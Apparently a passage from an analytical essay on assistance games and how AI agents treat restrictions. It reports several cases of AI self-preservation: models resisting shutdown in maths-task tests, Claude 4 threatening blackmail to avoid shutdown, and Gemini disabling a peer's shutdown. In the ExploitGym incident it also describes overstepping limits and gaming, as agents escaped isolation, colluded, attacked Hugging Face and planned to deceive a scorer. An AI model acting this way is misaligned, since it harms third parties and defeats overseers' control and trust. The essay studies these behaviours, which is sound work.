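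The researchers also tried rewarding the standard method's assistant only for its own correct actions. This made the assistant slightly more helpful, but they warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might have an incentive to stop the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself. Sharing the reward removes that incentive.

### Newer methods and language models

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines a robot that is hard to correct even though it is still learning. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes. Shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants shape A and puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes she is acting as she would alone, this move is certain if she wants A and has a probability of one half if she wants B. A robot that initially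 gave A a 30% probability raises it to only 46%, then puts a block on top and completes the wrong shape. She cannot prevent this if the robot initially gives B a probability above two-thirds.

The paper's solution is for the robot to assume that she chooses her moves partly for their effect on it. If she had wanted B, she could have put the block on top, which the robot could not have misunderstood, so putting it at the side indicates A. Someone who hears that Alice ate "some" of the cookies infers in the same way that she didn't eat them all. The paper proves that in a certain class of games, this reasoning lets the robot identify the person's goal after one move, whatever the robot believed at first.

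That makes the robot easier to redirect between goals it already considers possible. It also makes the robot almost immediately certain of its goal, so uncertainty about the goal no longer gives it a reason to accept a later shutdown order. If the person wants a shape the robot has not considered, the robot may quickly become certain of the wrong one.

Language models may help with that problem because they can suggest goals nobody listed in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends assistance games to goals that people express in ordinary language and may change during a conversation. It reports that keeping an explicit record of likely goals helped agents follow the user's preferences in three kinds of task.

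The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built can also revise its list of possible goals after each message, so it can later add a goal it missed at first. But it still depends on a language model to suggest the right interpretation and score it sensibly.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also improve on the 2018 experiments with questions in two ways. They point out that an agent that asks whatever will teach it most may ask about things that do not affect its task. Their assistant avoids this by weighing each question's effect on the outcome. They also gave the assistant a different model of the user from the one that generated the answers, which is a harder test than one in which the agent's assumptions are exactly right.

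*AssistanceZero* outlines a way to train language models through assistance games. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. This would reward useful questions and reduce the incentive to mislead the user, because the judge would score the assistant against the real task. The assistant could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The paper leaves the experiment to future work.

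### Restrictions and learning in the same experiment

| Experiment | Limit the agent could ignore or undo | How far its uncertainty fell |
|---|---|---|
| Lavaland | None | It learned nothing about lava |
| Mindermann and colleagues | None | Often to almost zero |
| Milli and colleagues | Any order | Until it followed only optimal orders |
| *AssistanceZero* | A player's removal of a block | As far as one house allowed |
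| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | None | Until another question was not worth asking |

In Lavaland, nobody had fenced off the lava or told the robot to avoid it, so the experiment tested whether the robot could infer a missing rule rather than whether it would respect an existing one. The Minecraft assistant could have replaced a block the player had removed, but the tests measured how much it helped and did not check whether it overrode corrections.

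Milli and colleagues came closest to combining the two conditions, since their robot was free to disobey and kept learning. But it received every order whether or not it obeyed, and its actions did not affect later rounds, so it could neither gain nor lose by disabling a switch or preventing the human from giving more orders. The experiment tested whether the robot would keep obeying, but not whether it would interfere with the human's control. Overman and Bayati let their agent avoid oversight across many steps, but they gave it the reward instead of making it infer what the human wanted.

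A modified Lavaland could test both. Alice could close a gate across a shortcut when she knew of a danger beyond it, and sometimes leave it closed by mistake. The robot could force the gate for a small loss of reward, ask her about it, or look for other evidence of what lay beyond. Researchers could record when the robot forced the gate as it learned more, then repeat the test with a robot whose prior left out the danger. If the theory is right, a robot that maximizes expected utility should force the gate once it is confident enough that the shortcut is safe, and the robot with the faulty prior should do so even when Alice closed the gate for a good reason.

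## How language models treat restrictions

Rohin Shah likes assistance games as a framework but does not work on them, because he expects advanced AI to come from scaled-up deep learning. An assistance-game agent keeps an explicit probability for each thing people might want, but developers do not write anything like that into a language model. Training searches through many possible programs for one that performs well on the training examples, and the program it finds then does the reasoning. Many different programs would behave the same way on those examples, and only some of them would treat a restriction as evidence of what people want.

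Suppose the server agent is a language model, and its developers gave it a low score in training whenever it got past a permission block. Training might have produced a program that takes a block as a sign that the designers object, or equally one that leaves blocks alone because getting past them lowers its score. Nobody could tell the two apart from their behaviour in training, but they would differ on a job where the agent believed the scoring could not detect what it had done. Whether a model reasons like an agent in an assistance game is therefore an empirical question.

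### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model should obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into one of several categories that call for a refusal or a safer kind of answer. Those categories do not include instructions given without a reason. Each instruction also has one of five levels of authority, which are, from highest to lowest, Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date this order to September 2025. Nothing in a conversation can override Root-level instructions.

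OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that when instructions conflict, a model should give priority to the "letter and spirit" of the one with more authority. OpenAI wants its models to follow this chain of command rather than pursue the company's goals on their own initiative. An assistance-game agent, by contrast, obeys only when obeying serves what the designers want. The Model Spec is closer to the proposals that rank obedience above the task, though it leaves models some room to infer the purpose of instructions at each level of authority.

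If the server agent treats a written rule against wiping the volume purely as evidence of what its designers want, it wipes the volume once it is about 85% confident that the rule is out of date. On the natural reading of "letter and spirit", a model can't use a rule's purpose to set aside its wording, so the agent should not wipe the volume however confident it is.

A silent permission block is harder to fit in because it is not an instruction in words. Two principles that OpenAI added for agents in September 2025 come closer to covering it. Under the first, an agent should act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, as a consultant does under a contract. Under the second, it should minimize and disclose irreversible actions, and prefer reversible ones. Nobody has agreed to let the server agent use the second account, so it lacks permission even though the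 account is open. Following the second principle, it might archive the volume instead of wiping it. But "implicitly agreed" still leaves the agent to judge what the user would accept, and an agent with a mistaken model of the user can misjudge this as easily as it can in an assistance game.

A model can also go wrong by following the spirit of a rule. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (2025), which discusses an earlier version of the spec, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that the system works well only if models follow the spirit of their rules, and that language models are good at this. But he worried about what more capable models would do under logical pressure. He compared this to Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which robots reason from a duty to protect individual people to a duty to humanity that can override their other rules.

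OpenAI presents the Model Spec as a target and does not claim that its models already meet it.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known experiments on restrictions concern shutdown. Thorstad summarizes the largest in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model received a warning that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

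In those runs the models had instructions to finish the problems but none to accept shutdown. When a user prompt told them to comply, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the researchers explicitly told it to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its resistance fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

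A Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, described in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025). The model had to request maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. On its third request, it learned that the next request would shut it down, so complying meant never submitting its answers. The researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

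| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| In advance, that a shutdown message might come and it must comply | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

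The 93% failure rate in the first version is close to Palisade's 88% to 95%, but the two teams measured different things. Palisade counted successful sabotage, while Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure. A model that looked through its files and then shut down had therefore failed. A model that stopped to ask which instruction mattered more would also have failed, although under the theory an uncertain agent should ask. Some failures were attempts to obey. Gemini sometimes made no request because it thought stopping was the way to accept shutdown, which is why the clearer instructions also explained what to do.

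With the clearer instructions, neither o3 nor the smaller o4-mini resisted in 500 runs each. The researchers do not claim that the wording would work everywhere. Palisade's own clarified prompts did less well in their test. A true failure rate of up to about 0.3% is also compatible with 1,000 runs without a failure. At that rate, a company that launched 20,000 agents would see about 60 failures.

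### Ambiguity or indifference

Google DeepMind attributes the resistance to ambiguous instructions. The same user gave the model two conflicting orders without making clear which took priority. Palisade's researchers had not claimed that the models wanted to survive either, and attributed the behaviour to something like a drive to finish tasks.

The researchers also used a language model, with some human checking, to classify what Gemini wrote in its reasoning after the shutdown message. In the first version of the test, it wondered in 33% of the failed runs whether the message was part of the real challenge. When it had an advance warning, that share rose to 89%. Per 1,000 runs, this means that the warning cut failures with no sign of such suspicion from about 620 to about 18. Failures in which the model suspected a puzzle fell much less, from about 310 to about 140. (The classification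 covered only failed runs, so it does not show how often a model suspected a puzzle and complied anyway.)

This fits the theory of restrictions as evidence surprisingly well. A restriction gives an agent reason to hold back only if the agent believes that whoever wrote it wanted it obeyed. Puzzle designers create obstacles for people to overcome, and they might well add a stern warning to make the puzzle harder. An agent that suspects it is in a puzzle can therefore understand the warning and still have little reason to obey it. One of the researchers compares the model to a player in an escape room who is told that taking the key will end the game.

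A commenter on the post was less forgiving, arguing that someone told to take a maths quiz and to let anyone who comes in take their pen would hardly hide the pen. The second row of the table partly supports this complaint, since an order that a model must comply leaves little doubt about what the user wants. But Gemini obeyed that order five times out of six, and in most of the other runs it treated the order as possibly insincere.

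Another commenter argued that ambiguity was not the cause. In this commenter's view, the models infer that shutdown would stop them from finishing their task, as an agent with almost any goal would, but for now they give explicit instructions more weight. A prompt that forbids resisting shutdown would then block one bad plan and leave others, such as reporting the user to the government. The researcher replied that the results require only that a model protect a task it has just been given, not that it protect itself in every context, and that developers can control the first behavior by stating which instructions take precedence. The commenter was not reassured, because a model that infers anew with each task that staying on is useful will resist shutdown about as often as one that always aims to stay on.

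The researcher suggested telling a model that its most important duty is never to do anything its creators would disapprove of if they were fully informed. This instruction nearly states the objective of an assistance game. Somebody then asked whether a general statement like "your real goal is to obey the intent of the user" would have stopped the resistance in these tests. The commenter guessed that it would not, and the researcher agreed, arguing that the model did not know the user's intent and was in a very strange situation. If they are right, a language model can accept the right objective and still defeat a restriction because it misunderstands the person who imposed it.

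Ambiguity explains Grok 4's resistance less well. An explicit statement that shutdown mattered more than the task should have removed any doubt about priority, yet resistance fell only from 72% to 67%. Stronger wording then removed nearly all of it. Grok 4 seems to weigh instructions more by how forcefully they are worded than by what the user wants. It might also have treated the situation as a puzzle, which the published rates alone cannot rule out.

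Thorstad also concludes from Google DeepMind's results that resistance disappears when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. The original experiment does not support the part about reasons. The researchers tried to provoke any instinct for self-preservation by telling Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced, but they added this to instructions that had already produced full compliance, so there was no resistance left for a reason to remove. A better test would leave it unclear which instruction took precedence and explain only why someone needed the machine off, for example to replace a failing disk. An agent that reads restrictions as evidence should comply more often when it learns of a good reason, while one that only ranks instructions should not.

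Thorstad's main conclusion is that the Palisade experiment does not show that future systems would resist shutdown when continuing would be catastrophic. This claim is more cautious and holds up better. The experiment involved one task in which nobody stood to suffer significant harm, and one model in thirteen accounted for most of the stubborn resistance. However, ambiguity does not explain every result. Thorstad also describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails about a supervisor who planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Doubt about its designers' priorities could not plausibly have led the model to think they wanted blackmail, although it may again have doubted that the situation was real.

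These models are now old, with o3 scheduled to retire from ChatGPT in August 2026, and experiments on newer models have had mixed results. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), another Google DeepMind team found that the risk of scheming or sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the goal's importance. Such language was also very rare in the prompts businesses actually use.

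But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, led by Dawn Song, did not emphasize goals in this way and still found strong resistance to the shutdown of another model. Gemini 3 Flash disabled a peer model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of friendly interaction. A drive to finish its own task is a less likely explanation here. The result does not show whether the model predicted that its users would approve or did not consider their wishes at all.

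### The Hugging Face incident

In the shutdown tests, a model may often not have known what its user wanted. That explanation is much weaker for the agents in an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

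Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the specified weakness. The agents discussed this rule at length and went to great trouble to get around it. They also recognized that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their tasks. Of 533 agents that had already been exchanging messages for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

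Ambiguity therefore explains much less in ExploitGym than in the maths test, where clearer wording corrected the behaviour. The rule in ExploitGym was already clear, and the agents treated it as a problem to solve. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the behaviour may not be typical. But the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, although OpenAI had switched off some of its cyber safeguards for the evaluation.

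Many of the agents had no honest way to succeed. According to the report, roughly 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness, which is an unintended flaw in the benchmark. An agent given one of these targets could report failure or look for a way to cheat, and most of the agents that gathered on the message board had started by looking for a way to cheat.

OpenAI had tried to stop something similar a few days earlier. In late June, an agent gained administrator access to an internal software store that agents were also using to leave messages for one another. OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed the fault that had given agents this access, and moved to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. Within about a day of the restart, new agents were communicating through the store by another route. This is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy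 on a large scale. A silent fix like this is also poor evidence of what designers want, because later agents see only that one thing happens not to work.

### Uncertainty about a score

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They did not simply submit it, because they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked, and less to steal answer keys, since they already had the answers.

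The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI was not running that check, and any agent could have received a perfect score by submitting the computed flag. Their uncertainty about their score gave them a reason to attack.

Suppose a pass is worth 10 units to an agent that already has the flag, and the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the scorer checks how the flag was obtained. Submitting immediately is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit. If the agent could study the scorer first, it would submit at once if it found no check, and if it found one, it would manage to fool it, say, one time in three. Studying the scorer first is therefore worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1/3 × 10 = 4 units, 3 more than submitting immediately. If the information about the scorer is behind another company's security, the agent has a 3-unit incentive to break in. An agent that knew there was no check would still have cheated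 on its own task, but it would have had nothing to learn from Hugging Face.

The value of information gives a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone, because the robot can learn from a human's decision about whether to use it. Here, it gave the agents a reason to defeat a restriction, because they hoped to find information behind it.

An agent whose objective was to satisfy its designers' wishes would value the same information differently. It would infer from the rule that they want to know whether it can exploit this particular weakness. A faked pass would mislead them, so learning how to fake one has zero or negative value to the agent. The designers would also almost certainly object to an attack on another company, and the agent counts that objection as a loss whether or not anyone finds out. Such an agent can still be tempted to learn about people's wishes without their permission.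 "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges this problem for robots with other sources of information. But the agent has to weigh what it would learn against what people would think of its methods.

The agents in the incident seem to have treated the rule mainly as information about the scorer. OpenAI's instructions may have encouraged this, because they mixed a statement about what the designers want (an agent should use only the specified weakness) with one about the score (other approaches would fail). At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people.

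Score-seeking does not explain all of the agents' behavior. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, to gather information for the rest. Many of them believed they had already spoiled their chances by looking at the computed flag, so they may have thought they had little to lose, but the experiments still offered them no benefit. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help "peers", similar to what Song found with Gemini.

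The agents may also have taken requests from one another as instructions. One researcher pointed out that they had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in some situations. In October 2025, OpenAI had allowed models to sometimes give implicit authority to what they read through their tools, if doing so matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. An attack on another company fails both conditions, but agents have to apply those conditions themselves.

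### Reading the agents' reasoning

Much of this evidence comes from what models write as they work through a problem before acting. This text is a good indication of what a model has taken into account. If an agent writes that an action is outside its task and then takes it anyway, ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the action well. For this reason, the Hugging Face incident was not a simple misunderstanding.

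A model's written reasoning may not reveal its motive, because a model can write down a reason that did not cause its behaviour or act on a consideration that it never writes down. In the maths test, Google DeepMind's researchers used Gemini's reasoning to form the hypothesis that the model was unsure which instruction took priority, then tested it by changing the instructions. The resulting change in behaviour is stronger evidence than the written reasoning, because it would stand even if that reasoning were misleading.

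Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model that made up most of the agents in the incident, so they could not rerun the evaluation with, say, a scorer whose workings the agents knew. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They found that these copies tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it misled them on purpose.

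Some evidence suggests that the agents' reasoning was candid. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so they have had less pressure to make it look good. The agents carefully disguised their actions but apparently didn't try to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen both. They also wrote openly about faking evidence, which an agent that wanted to hide its motives would probably not have done.

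Wijk and colleagues also quote an agent that reasoned differently. When it came across the attack, it suspected that another agent had uploaded harmful datasets to run its own code, called this malicious, and decided not to take part.
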